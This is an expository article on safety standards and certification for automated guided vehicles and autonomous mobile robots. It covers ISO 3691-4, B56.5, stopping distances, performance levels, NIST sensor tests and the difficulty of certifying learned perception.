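# Safety standards for autonomous mobile robots and the certification of learned behavior

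## Driverless trucks, their safety standards and who checks them

A driverless industrial truck is a powered truck that transports loads automatically. Factories and warehouses use them to carry pallets, tow carts and bring parts to assembly lines, often on floors where people are also walking and driving forklifts. A loaded truck can weigh several tonnes, and the main danger is that it can hit someone or pin them against a rack. Safety standards for these machines go back to the 1970s. The two most important today are the international standard ISO 3691-4 and the American standard ANSI/ITSDF B56.5.

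Both belong to a tradition in which engineers specify in advance what a machine will sense and how it will react. For example, a truck stops when its laser scanner detects anything closer than a set limit. Truck makers now also build in behavior that no engineer wrote down rule by rule. A camera system may have learned from example images to tell a person from a pallet, and a truck may repeat a route that it recorded while somebody drove it. The central question here is whether a method meant for specified behavior can also be used to certify learned behavior. The answer depends largely on who checks what before a truck operates near workers.

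### Fixed paths and planned paths

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows a path laid out in advance. The path may be a wire under the floor, a strip of magnetic tape, or a line defined only in software, which the vehicle follows by sighting reflectors on the walls. If a pallet blocks the path, the vehicle typically stops and waits. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) uses a map of the site to plan its own path to its destination. It locates itself by comparing sensor readings with the map, and if something blocks its path, it may plan another way around.

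ASTM, an American standards body, publishes test methods for both sorts of vehicle, which Automated Warehouse's catalogue *Mobile Robot Standards* summarizes. When testers repeat the same obstacle test, a vehicle that updates its map as it drives may behave differently from one with a static map, partly because obstacles can stay in the updated map for varying lengths of time. Another ASTM method measures how much kinetic energy a vehicle loses when an object appears within the range of its safety sensor. This method applies only where the vehicle should stop, not where it should drive around the object.

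The safety standards treat trucks that follow a fixed route and trucks that plan their own largely alike. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, lists both "automated guided vehicle" and "autonomous mobile robot" as examples of driverless industrial trucks. It defines a truck's path as the area that the truck sweeps with its load and any trailers, however that path was chosen. Personnel detection protects people by sensing anyone in the truck's path and making the truck slow or stop. A truck needs this function whether it follows tape or plans its own route.

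### Trained models, frozen and still learning

A trained model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted using examples. To make a model that finds people in camera images, developers collect many images and mark the people in each. The procedure runs an image through the model, compares the output with the marks and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. No one writes down what a person looks like, and an engineer cannot read it from the finished parameters the way one can read a line of code that cuts the motor when a measured distance falls below two meters.

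Once training is over, the developer can freeze the model's parameters, so that it always gives the same answer to the same image. A tester can then try one version on many images and count the misses, and the count will still describe the model running in the truck a year later. A frozen model can still be unsafe. If hardly any training images showed a person crouching under a tarpaulin, the model may miss such a person, and may keep missing them for as long as it is in service. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one that comes from the design, the specification or the software and recurs whenever the same conditions do.

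A model that keeps learning after delivery adjusts its parameters using data from use. It may get better at recognizing the forklifts in one warehouse while getting worse at recognizing something else it used to recognize. The test results from before delivery then apply only to the earlier version of the model.

Redrawing a map after someone moves a rack does not count as learning in this sense, because it changes the robot's data but not the procedure that engineers wrote to use the data. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the word "autonomous" whether a vehicle contains a trained model. An AMR can plan its own path and update its map without one, while an AGV that follows magnetic tape can carry a camera that depends on one.

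### The layers of machinery standards

Machinery standards come in three types. Type-A standards set out concepts and design principles for all machinery. The main one is ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment and risk reduction. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one type of safeguard, across many kinds of machine. For example, ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a control system carries out its safety functions, which are functions, such as stopping for a person, that reduce a risk and could increase it if they fail. IEC 61496-3, also type B, covers the class of sensor that includes laser safety scanners. Each type-C standard covers a single category of machine.

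ISO 3691-4 is a type-C standard, so its requirements take precedence over those of type-A and type-B standards where they differ, for trucks designed and built to it. It references several dozen other documents, including ISO 12100, both parts of ISO 13849 and three IEC standards on sensors and the detection of persons. Anyone who claims to follow ISO 3691-4 must also follow some or all of the content of these documents. Many of the requirements for a truck's safety sensors therefore come from documents written for presses, robot cells and packaging lines as well.

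The layers also differ in legal weight. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 sets broad health and safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements covered by that standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which lists these standards, explains that a type-A standard alone is not enough for this presumption. A type-B standard is enough only when a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the type-B solution is adequate for the machine in question. However, a type-B standard that specifies a separately sold safety component, such as a safety scanner, gives that component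 its own presumption, even before anyone has chosen a truck for it.

### What ISO 3691-4 covers

Europe's earlier standard for driverless trucks, EN 1525, was nineteen pages long in English and was withdrawn in May 2020 (SIST, *Safety of industrial trucks*, 1997). The first edition of ISO 3691-4 had appeared a few months before. The second edition, published in June 2023, runs to more than seventy pages. It sets requirements for the truck (brakes, speed control, stability, the detection of persons), ways of verifying them, and rules on the information manufacturers must provide. An annex covers preparing the operating zone, the defined area in which a truck works, because the condition of that area significantly affects safety. The standard applies to the truck's whole system, including any control system and guidance equipment elsewhere in the building.

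ISO 3691-4 does not apply to remote-controlled trucks or to trucks steered only by rails or other mechanical guides. It also excludes the additional hazards of public roads, military use, explosive atmospheres and severe conditions such as freezers. It does not cover the hazards of trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to everyone "without specific training, instruction or awareness", and refers the reader to a standard on personal care robots for those. Because it excludes public zones, the standard can assume that somebody controls who enters the workplace and can instruct them, an assumption that does not hold for a robot delivering parcels through a shopping mall.

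Between the 2020 and 2023 editions, ISO added a list of hazards outside the scope, two definitions ("active detection field" and "operational stop") and new requirements in twelve subclauses, on matters such as seats, exhaust emissions, electrostatic charges and errors of fitting. The foreword's list of main changes does not include machine learning. A third edition is in draft. BSI's *BS EN ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* (2026) is the British issue of the draft, dated 17 June 2026. EVS's *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), the draft's entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, reproduces its scope, which still excludes public zones and does not mention machine learning.

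Manufacturers may still put trained models into trucks despite this silence, but they have to satisfy the same requirements as manufacturers that don't. How hard this is depends on what the model does. A model that only helps the truck find a pallet doesn't change the safety case for personnel detection, but one that performs personnel detection has to meet requirements written around sensors with known, specified responses.

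EN ISO 3691-4:2023 is a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the Directive's requirements that the standard covers. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text on 5 May 2023 (CEN, *ISO 3691-4:2023*, 2023). According to EVS (2023), Europe adopted the ISO text unchanged, and the standard is linked to the Directive. The legal effect begins only with publication in the Official Journal. The list that the European Commission published in the summer of 2023 contained Parts 1, 5 and 6 of the ISO 3691 series but not Part 4, which the Commission added later.

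That status ends on 20 January 2027, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) repeals the Directive's entire list of harmonised standards from the same day. According to IBF Solutions, a firm that specializes in machinery safety, the Commission is preparing a first list under the Regulation, expects to publish it before the end of 2026 and will probably carry over the vast majority of the old entries. Following ISO 3691-4 will bring no presumption of conformity under the Regulation unless the standard is on the new list.

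### The American standards

ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 is older than ISO 3691-4 but has a similar scope. A subcommittee formed in the 1970s produced the first edition in 1978, and the Industrial Truck Standards Development Foundation (ITSDF) has managed the responsible committee since 2005. The standard covers the design, operation and maintenance of unmanned guided vehicles that are not mechanically restrained to a track, and the system they belong to. It also applies to trucks originally built for a driver and later converted to run automatically (ANSI, 2024). Part II is for users of the vehicles, Part III is for manufacturers and system suppliers, and Part IV covers automated functions on trucks that also have a driver (ANSI, 2019, since updated for the 2024 edition).

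The 2019 revision changed far more than the latest one, in 2024. *Updated Safety Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from MHI, the American trade association for material handling, reports that the standard no longer applied to closed areas that personnel may not enter and that have suitable interlocks and safeguards. The committee also revised the rules on clearance between vehicle and wall, on object detection, and on the classification and marking of areas with limited clearance, and it expanded the glossary. For 2024, ANSI lists changes to training requirements for people, a test of drawbar pull, compliance with other standards, and serial numbers, along with minor edits to the glossary and appendices. Neither list includes changes related to machine learning.

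New editions of a standard come into use slowly. CasterHQ, a wheel manufacturer, consulted ITSDF's public list in September 2026. Its article *ANSI/ITSDF B56.5-2024 AGV Safety Standard Is in Effect* gives 16 December 2025 as the effective date of the 2024 edition. The 2019 edition, effective since August 2020, was still listed, so two similar trucks in one aisle may well have paperwork that refers to different editions.

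Two further American standards fill gaps. ANSI/A3 R15.08, from the robotics industry's association, covers industrial mobile robots, including mobile platforms that carry a robot arm, which do not fit neatly under either truck standards or robot standards. Part 1, published in 2020, covers the robot as delivered by its manufacturer. Part 2, which Automated Warehouse dates to October 2023, covers integration, which is turning one or more robots into a system for a particular job. Part 3 was planned to cover users. UL 3100, from the safety-testing company UL, has been in effect since May 2021 and applies to battery-powered mobile platforms in commercial and industrial settings. While UL was still developing the standard, MHI described its focus as the electrical system, including batteries and chargers, with the aim of preventing shock and fire. The evaluation also covers autonomous functions.

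Speakers at a 2020 MHI seminar found that standards tended to address either AGVs or AMRs, with little overlap. They advised buyers choosing among the standards to consider how large the vehicle is and how badly it could hurt someone at full speed. This is a rough guide, but it focuses on the hazard rather than the machine's label.

### What "certified" means

No public authority in the EU or the United States inspects each new model of driverless truck before it goes on sale. When a supplier calls a truck "certified", the word can refer to very different acts by different people.

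EU law requires conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements, and for most machinery the manufacturer carries it out alone. The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs and tests the truck, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Annex IV to the Machinery Directive contains a fairly short list of machines and components subject to stricter rules, and driverless trucks are not on it. Following ISO 3691-4 is voluntary, but a manufacturer that departs from the standard must show by other means that the truck is safe enough. During the changeover to the Machinery Regulation, a declaration under the Directive may already state that the product also conforms to the Regulation, according to the questions and answers that accompany CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new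 Machinery Regulation* (2024).

Devices that detect the presence of persons, by contrast, are on the Annex IV list. The manufacturer may still assess them itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated for such work. The notified body either examines a specimen of the product (type examination) or approves and monitors the manufacturer's entire quality system.

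Suppose a truck maker buys a laser safety scanner whose manufacturer holds a type-examination certificate for it. The scanner stops the truck when it detects an object inside a set area, called the protective field. The truck maker mounts the scanner, connects it to the brakes, sets the size of the field, tests the result and signs its own declaration for the truck. An outsider has examined the scanner, but no outsider has to check its mounting height, the size of the field at full speed or the tires' grip on a dusty floor. A mistake in any of these can keep the truck from stopping in time, even if the scanner works perfectly. If the truck maker advertises "certified safety", the certificate may well cover only the scanner.

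This arrangement leaves a gap for learned perception, in which a trained model interprets sensor data. The Directive's stricter rules for safety components apply only to components that a company places on the market separately. A truck maker that develops its own camera-based personnel detection and sells it only as part of its trucks is selling a machine outside Annex IV, so it can declare conformity by itself. If a sensor company sold an identical device separately, Annex IV would cover it. The Machinery Regulation partly closes this gap with new categories for certain machine-learning systems.

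Manufacturers can also choose to pay a test house to assess a complete truck against ISO 3691-4, B56.5 or UL 3100. The resulting certificate can be strong evidence because an experienced outsider has examined the whole machine, but in the EU the manufacturer must still make its own declaration of conformity. The certificate's value also depends on what the test house examined. For example, a certificate for batteries and chargers does not show that the truck will stop for people.

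American law has no general counterpart to the manufacturer's declaration. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. B56.5 is not legally binding by itself, but ANSI notes that authorities may use it as a guide when writing rules, and government inspectors can cite an industry standard as evidence that the industry recognized a hazard. An employer that runs the trucks therefore has its own reasons to know what the supplier did. CasterHQ suggests asking the supplier which edition of B56.5 the vehicle's design and documents follow, and whether the vehicle was originally a truck with a driver.

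## Detecting a person and stopping in time

To keep a driverless truck from hitting someone, a sensor detects an object ahead, a safety controller checks whether the object is too close for the truck's current speed, and the brakes stop the truck. A collision can still happen when every part works properly. For example, if a scanner detects a worker two meters away and the truck needs three meters to stop, the truck will hit the worker.

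EN 1525, the old European standard, only required the detection device to generate a signal that the brakes could use to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German test house, calls this one of the major differences between the two standards, because an assessor now must examine the brakes as well as the sensor.

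### From the laser beam to the brakes

The usual sensor is a safety laser scanner. A rotating mirror sends pulses of infrared light out in a flat fan, often only about ten centimeters above the floor. When a pulse hits something, some of the light scatters back, and the scanner uses the time it took to return to calculate the distance. It compares the distance at each angle with a stored boundary, the edge of the protective field. If something is inside the boundary, the scanner switches off an output signal. The truck may drive only while that signal is on, so a cut cable also stops it.

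This comparison uses only distances, so a shin, the corner of a pallet and a roll of carpet all stop the truck in the same way. Marvel and Bostelman, in *Towards Mobile Manipulator Safety Standards*, a 2013 review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that users expect such systems to tell humans from other things, although the sensors can generally detect only that an object has intruded. This is mostly an advantage for safety, because engineers don't have to anticipate every uniform, body shape or way of walking, as long as some part of the person crosses the scan plane (the flat sheet of space that the laser sweeps) and reflects enough light. But the truck also stops for harmless objects. Passive infrared sensors, which respond to body heat, would be more selective, but at the time of the review they had no performance standard of their own, and the international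 guidance on detecting people did not accept them as the only protection.

The safety controller selects a field to match the truck's motion. It uses a long field at high speed, a short one at low speed, and one bent toward the inside of the curve when the truck turns. With a single fixed field long enough for full speed, the truck would keep stopping for walls and could never approach a rack or turn into a narrow aisle. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, offers scanners with up to 100 switchable fields. Pilz's *Safe automation of automated guided vehicle systems* describes a similar arrangement for freely navigating vehicles, with a small safety controller between the scanners and the drive. ISO 3691-4 calls such non-contact equipment a "virtual bumper", and ISO notes that its signal can make the truck change speed or path as well as stop. Many trucks use an outer field that slows them down before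 the protective field has to stop them.

Switching fields can itself cause a failure to stop in time. If a faulty speed reading makes the controller select the short field while the truck is moving fast, the truck will stop too late even though the scanner measures every distance correctly. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment, considers a truck that meets a person in an aisle. If the person stands in the middle, with no room to pass at a clearance of 500 mm, the protective stop has to work. If the person stands to one side, ordinary navigation software may find a way around, and the truck may have to slow down and shrink its fields to take it. The software that plans the detour doesn't need a safety rating, but the field switching and speed change need to be verified because they determine whether the truck can still stop if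 the person steps back into its way.

According to ANSI's summary of the 2023 edition, ISO 3691-4 requires brakes that act when the power supply fails and engage automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection, under the load, floor, friction and slope conditions that the manufacturer specifies. The truck must also stop if it exceeds its rated speed, since every protective field is designed for some maximum speed. B56.5 applies a similar principle to emergency brakes, which engage mechanically and need power or an outside force to release them.

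### Working out the stopping distance

A truck keeps moving at its old speed while the scanner confirms the detection, the controller reacts and the brakes engage. Only then does it begin to slow. If *v* is the speed, *t* the total response time and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

For example, a truck that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs 1.575 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, about walking pace. It covers 0.45 m before the brakes take hold and 1.125 m while braking. At 0.3 m/s, it needs only 0.135 m, with 0.09 m before the brakes take hold and 0.045 m while braking. Reducing the speed by a factor of five shortens the stopping distance by a factor of almost twelve, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

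The protective field has to be longer than the distance the formula gives, because the scanner's measurements have some error, brakes wear, and the floor may not allow the deceleration the formula assumes. If dust or oil cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the truck from the example needs 2.7 m to stop, and a field that had half a meter to spare is too short by more than half a meter.

The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The truck takes 1.8 s to stop after detecting someone, and a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers nearly three meters in that time. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, accounts for people's approach speed, and Leuze recommends it for calculating the safety distance. The central requirement of ISO 3691-4, as TÜV Rheinland quotes it, concerns a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland lists as a limitation that the 2020 edition does not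 cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The scope clause of the 2023 edition does not mention them.

The same arithmetic explains why bumpers suit slow trucks. A bumper is a soft or springy part with a switch inside. It triggers a stop only when it touches something, so the truck has to stop within the distance the bumper can compress. The truck from the example would need a bumper that can compress by about 14 cm at 0.3 m/s, and one more than 1.5 m deep at 1.5 m/s.

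Bumpers also have to limit force. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, compared the limits in two standards. The 2012 edition of B56.5 allowed 134 newtons. EN 1525 allowed 250 newtons on an upright cylinder the size of a lower leg, 750 on a thicker one lying down, and 400 once the bumper had been compressed in a stop from full speed with a full load. Neither standard specified whether its limits came from biomechanical research. Injury criteria then under discussion for robot arms limited the clamping force on a lower leg to 140 newtons, slightly above the B56.5 limit and well below those in EN 1525.

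In NIST's bumper tests, detecting a collision was a bigger problem than limiting its force. The researchers mounted a polycarbonate bumper on a robot arm and then on a guided vehicle, and drove it into instrumented cylinders. The forces in head-on collisions stayed well below the limits. But the bumper's forward-facing switch did not detect collisions at angles of more than 30 degrees. When the cylinder struck from the side within 100 mm of the vehicle's body, the switch did not trigger within the load limits of the test rig. A bumper that passes a frontal force test can therefore still push into someone at a corner. Norcross and colleagues suggested that the standards should include tests of whether a bumper triggers at different angles and speeds.

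### Cylinders in place of people

The standards test a truck's braking with simple test bodies instead of people. B56.5 and EN 1525 shared two. One is an upright cylinder, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall, that represents a lower leg. The other is a cylinder, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, that lies on the floor and represents a person who has fallen. B56.5, the American standard, later added a flat plate, 500 mm square, to represent the highly reflective materials found in factories.

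Marvel and Bostelman describe how B56.5 used these bodies to test non-contact sensors. The tester places each body at the vehicle's safe stopping distance, in the center and at the far left and right edges of the vehicle's path. Each body is set upright or lying down, at 0 and 45 degrees to the path. Testing at the edges matters because a scanner that is mounted slightly askew, or whose field is slightly too narrow, may still detect a body in the center. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) adds that the 2012 edition of B56.5 calls for tests at 50% and 100% of the vehicle's rated speed. Both descriptions predate the 2019 changes to the rules on object detection.

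ISO 3691-4 has its own subclause on tests for detecting people. TÜV Rheinland's guide lists "Test A & B" among the type tests, which are done on a specimen of the truck, but doesn't give the size, position or reflectivity of the test bodies. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a truck tested to ISO 3691-4 has passed the tests in B56.5, or vice versa. The two standards also word the goal differently. According to Marvel and Bostelman, B56.5 requires the vehicle to stop before its structure, mounted equipment or load hits an obstruction, while ISO 3691-4 refers to a stationary person.

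For fixed robot cells, ISO 13855 adjusts the test body to the height of the scan plane. The sensor must be able to detect a cylinder of diameter

d = H/15 + 50 mm

where *H* is the height of the detection zone in millimeters, up to 1,000. At a height of 300 mm this gives 70 mm, the same as the leg cylinder for trucks. At 100 mm, a more typical height for a truck's scanner, it gives about 57 mm. A scanner that could only just detect the truck standards' cylinder would thus be slightly too coarse for a robot cell with a scan plane at the same height.

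The surface of the test body matters as much as its size. A scanner depends on diffuse reflection, in which a surface scatters light in all directions, as white paper does. Black cloth absorbs most of the light. A mirror reflects nearly all of the light in one direction, which may not be back toward the scanner. The 2005 edition of B56.5 specified the dimensions of the two cylinders but not their surface, so a manufacturer could have tested with whatever surface its sensor detected most easily.

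### NIST's experiments

NIST tested how much this mattered. *Time of Flight Sensors Experiments Towards Vehicle Safety Standard Advancements*, by Bostelman and Shackleford, reports 21 tests that produced more than 120 data sets. The researchers mounted a sonar sensor, a flat-scanning laser sensor, a "flash" lidar that measures distances across a whole scene at once, and a color camera on two parked vehicles. They placed test pieces about one to four meters away: the two standard cylinders, flat plates, cinder blocks and a framed sheet of glass. They turned the pieces to different angles and covered some of them with cloth, foil or standard black paper that reflects 6% of light.

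| Test piece | Sonar | Flat laser scanner | 3D flash lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 70 mm cylinder | Same distance whether covered or not | Same distance whether covered or not | Weaker signal from black paper |
| Lying 200 mm cylinder | No signal once turned by 15 degrees | Detected, in metal or cardboard | Hard to detect at 2 m, lost beyond that without a background |
| Flat pieces | Detected head-on, mostly missed at an angle | Detected at all angles up to 45 degrees | Detected beyond 1 m, except with foil |
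| Glass panel | Detected head-on, missed or misplaced at 45 degrees | Detected head-on, missed at 45 degrees | Never detected |

The flat laser scanner did best by a wide margin, and its results hardly depended on color or material. Sonar did badly on surfaces turned away from it, and Bostelman and Shackleford concluded that it was not ready to be the only safety sensor on a vehicle working near people. The 3D lidar had trouble with a cylinder on the floor because the cylinder seemed to blend into the floor behind it, and the lidar's distance readings were sometimes off by as much as 0.35 m. Each of the three sensors failed on the glass panel in at least one position, though the laser scanner always detected the frame.

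Based on these results, Bostelman and Shackleford recommended adding a flat test piece half a meter square and testing it at 0 and 45 degrees. Test pieces for optical sensors should reflect 6% of the light or less, and those for sonar should have a highly reflective surface such as aluminum foil. These surfaces are meant to be hard for each type of sensor to detect. In 2010, NIST proposed a new test piece, coatings and performance requirements for detecting stationary pieces, and the B56.5 committee voted to accept them.

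Neither the sensors nor the test pieces moved in these experiments, and Bostelman and Shackleford recommended repeating them with moving ones. Even if a researcher can recognize a cylinder in a 3D image, software might not recognize it and stop a truck in time. In *Experiments Toward Non-contact Safety Standards for Automated Industrial Vehicles*, Bostelman, Hong and Madhavan had already evaluated an obstacle detection algorithm with a 3D range camera, also using objects sized to the American and British standards.

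### When someone steps in too late

If a person steps out from behind a rack one meter ahead of a truck that needs 1.575 m to stop, no scanner can prevent a collision. B56.5 used to have an exception for this case. It stated that the brakes could not be expected to work as designed if an object, such as a pedestrian stepping out at the last instant, suddenly appeared within the safe stopping distance.

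In *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) first used a winch to pull test pieces on a sled across the path of a moving vehicle, inside a stop zone two meters long. In the emergency braking runs, the vehicle always stopped past the point where the piece had crossed, so it would have hit the piece. But the vehicle's own position data differed from the laser-measured positions by half a meter on average, and the researchers could not be sure that each piece had entered inside the zone.

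Bostelman and colleagues then tried a simpler method that needed no data from the vehicle. They taped a printed grid to the floor, mounted a video camera on the ceiling and pushed the leg cylinder into the path when the vehicle was one meter away. At 1 m/s, the vehicle's average deceleration distance was 0.72 m when an emergency stop cut the drive and let it coast, and 0.23 m, or 68% less, under controlled braking. In faster runs, which the paper gives as 1.2 m/s in some places and 2 m/s in others, the distances were 0.71 m and 0.56 m respectively. In these faster runs, the vehicle kept its full speed for some time after the cylinder appeared. They suspected either a mechanical delay or software that postponed braking because it calculated that the vehicle still had enough room, but they could not say which.

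The coasting results partly reflect NIST's vehicle, which had no mechanical emergency brake, and the video measurements varied widely, so the results do not prove that controlled braking is better on trucks in general. They do show that a truck can lose much of its energy even when a collision is unavoidable. In the earlier example, with the person one meter away, the truck travels 0.45 m before it brakes and has 0.55 m left for braking. It reaches the person at about 1.07 m/s, with roughly half of its original kinetic energy. If it did not brake because the case fell under an exception, it would reach the person with all of that energy.

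ASTM reports that the B56.5 subcommittee agreed to require a reduction in energy. The proposed wording requires the vehicle to start braking when something suddenly appears in the sensing field, although it "may not be expected to stop in time". ASTM turned NIST's grid and video camera into a standard test. This especially helps buyers, who often can't read the vehicle's internal logs to see when it braked, as the manufacturer can. The tester first checks that the vehicle stops for a stationary cylinder, five times at half speed and five times at full speed, and then inserts the cylinder late, while the vehicle is approaching.

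### What a performance level means

Parts can break, so ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail dangerously, meaning that they would not act when needed. Its performance levels run from a to e, and each corresponds to a range of probabilities of such a failure in any one hour. A fault that stops the truck unnecessarily doesn't count.

The minimum level depends on the function. The examples in the right-hand column come from TÜV Rheinland and Pilz and apply to the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4.

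| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Examples of functions with this minimum |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | |
| b | 3 to 10 | Control of the parking brake, load handling |
| c | 1 to 3 | Overspeed detection, hold-to-run control in manual mode |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Personnel detection, control of the braking system, emergency stop |
| e | Less than 0.1 | |

Personnel detection must reach PL d. TÜV Rheinland counts 27 safety functions in the standard's list and notes that the standard sets no required level for steering, even though the tolerable speed for personnel detection depends on the direction of travel. Pilz adds that load handling may often need more than PL b, depending on the load's weight and energy.

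Designers reach a high performance level by combining reliable parts with redundancy and self-diagnosis. Suppose a switch in the stopping circuit fails dangerously once in fifty years of continuous operation, on average. Fifty years is about 438,000 hours, so the switch has about 2.3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the range for PL c. If the controller tests the switch frequently, detects nine out of ten dangerous faults and stops the truck when it finds one, only about 0.23 failures per million hours remain undetected, which is in the range for PL d. (A full calculation under ISO 13849-1 would also consider faults in the testing circuit.) Redundancy adds a second channel that can stop the truck on its own, so the function is lost only if both channels fail. This helps much less if the same cause, such as heat in a shared cabinet, can disable both, so the standard also requires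 measures against common causes.

The upper limit for PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year runs six million hours in total, so at that limit personnel detection could fail dangerously about six times a year across the fleet. This figure is a limit rather than a forecast, and a good design may fail a tenth as often and still be PL d.

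Each of those six failures would injure someone only if a person was in the truck's path before anyone noticed the fault, failed to get out of the way, and was hit hard enough to be hurt. Suppose that a fault stays hidden for four hours on average, until the next check, and that a person depends on the truck to stop once in every forty hours of operation. Then roughly one failure in ten would coincide with such a moment, and the fleet would see about 0.6 dangerous encounters a year. The risk is this low only where encounters are rare. On a floor where people cross in front of trucks every few minutes, almost every truck with a hidden fault would encounter a person within the hour, and the main remaining protection would be the workers' own alertness.

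The failure rate covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random. More importantly for learned behavior, it does not measure how often a working sensor overlooks someone, so PL d does not mean that the truck misses only one person in a million. The share of people a learned detector misses is a separate statistical question.

### Broken, wrongly designed, or working as designed

A truck can fail to stop for a person in three different ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

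In a random hardware failure, a working part breaks. For example, a transistor may short-circuit and keep the drive enabled after the scanner has switched off its signal. Nobody can predict when this will happen to a given truck, but engineers can estimate the rate from data on many similar parts. Redundancy and self-tests are effective against these failures because two parts seldom break at the same moment for unrelated reasons.

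A systematic failure is built in from the start. For example, a programmer may enter the wrong speed limit for a field, so that every truck with this software selects the short field at 1.5 m/s. A second controller running the same program would make the same mistake. No part has broken, so a failure rate for parts cannot capture the error. ISO 13849-1 addresses such errors through rules for how engineers specify, program, review and test the safety function.

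A sensor that works exactly as designed can also miss a person. In NIST's tests, the glass panel did not return the laser beam at 45 degrees, as expected from the physics of reflection. A self-test would have found nothing wrong, because the panel was beyond the sensor's limits. Extreme brightness can also cause errors, but these are usually safe because they make the vehicle stop. When a shiny plate stood in front of NIST's moving vehicle, false readings made the vehicle stop and start repeatedly. The industry's explanation is that the sensor standards require the scanner to shut down when a highly reflective surface blinds it.

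A truck's scanner can miss a person who is partly in the truck's path. Suppose a worker stands beside the aisle, with both feet outside the path, and bends across it to pick something up on the other side. The worker's head and chest are now in front of the truck, about a meter above the floor. The scan plane is ten centimeters above the floor, so it passes beneath them and the truck does not stop.

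Nothing has broken, so this is not a random hardware failure, and better parts or a second scanner at the same height would not help. From the manufacturer's point of view, the scanner did everything in its specification. It would also have passed every test with the standard bodies, which all stand or lie on the floor. To the manufacturer, this is the same kind of case as the glass panel.

The truck's specification relies on one flat scanning plane near the floor to detect people in the path. If workers at the site can be expected to bend over the aisle, that specification is mistaken, and the truck will repeat the error every time someone bends over in the same way, which makes it a systematic failure. ISO 3691-4 covers intended use and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which plausibly includes picking up a dropped box. The same event can therefore be a sensor limit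 for the company that sells the scanner and a systematic failure for the company that builds it into a truck. Calling it a systematic failure is more useful because it makes someone responsible for addressing it.

If a worker stands in the path and bends toward the truck, the scanner detects the legs and the truck starts to brake. But the worker's head may be more than half a meter closer than the ankles, so a truck with a tall enough front could hit the head even if it stops ten centimeters short of the ankles. Since the scanner detected the person, any mistake is in the margin that the engineers added to the stopping distance.

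Adding sensors helps only if they cover space the others miss. Bostelman and colleagues show that even four flat scanners, mounted at different places and angles, leave large gaps in front of a vehicle. MHL News' *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* raises the same problem with obstacles that overhang the path. In NIST's trials, a vertical scanner detected a black mock forklift tine, a leaning ladder and a raised plate, and the vehicle stopped before touching them, but the plate had to be in line with the sensor. The researchers also pushed a mannequin into the vehicle's path, right knee first, and the vehicle detected it early enough to stop without contact. This result is little evidence that the vehicle would stop in time for a person whose head enters the path first and whose legs never do.

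Marvel and Bostelman also noted that in 2013 neither the truck standards nor the robot standards covered a person carrying a large object into the vehicle's path. A worker carrying a long pipe at waist height can be well clear of the protective field while the pipe is not. The standards committee knew that its test pieces were crude substitutes for people. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman (2014), in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles*, report that the committee was considering adding a human-shaped test piece to the existing three. This would make the test more realistic, but it would also require choosing a posture, and stopping for a standing dummy does not show that a truck will stop for a bending one.

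A flat scanner will not detect a person bending over its scan plane, but engineers can work this out beforehand and lower the truck's speed or keep people out of that part of the aisle. Cameras and 3D sensors are attractive because they can cover the space above the plane. If a trained model interprets their images, however, engineers no longer have a boundary they can draw on the floor and test at its edges.

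## Operating zones and routes taught by demonstration

A truck that always stops for people in front of it can still crush someone against a rack. Its protective field covers the path ahead, and a person beside the path is safe only if there is enough room between the truck and the rack. ISO 3691-4 therefore sets requirements for the building as well as the truck. Anyone who claims to follow the 2023 edition must also follow its Annex A, which has about ten pages on preparing the operating zone. A truck taught a new route may enter a part of the building that nobody has prepared.

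### Four kinds of zone

According to ISO, fences or floor markings can show the boundary of an operating zone, but the boundary may exist only in the navigation system, where people on the floor can't see it. An operating hazard zone is a part of the operating zone that can expose a person to a hazard, for example because clearance is small or trucks pick up loads there. A restricted zone is an enclosed space meant to keep out unauthorized people, and a confined zone is one meant to keep out everyone. Authorized people are those designated by the user of the trucks and trained on the specific hazards.

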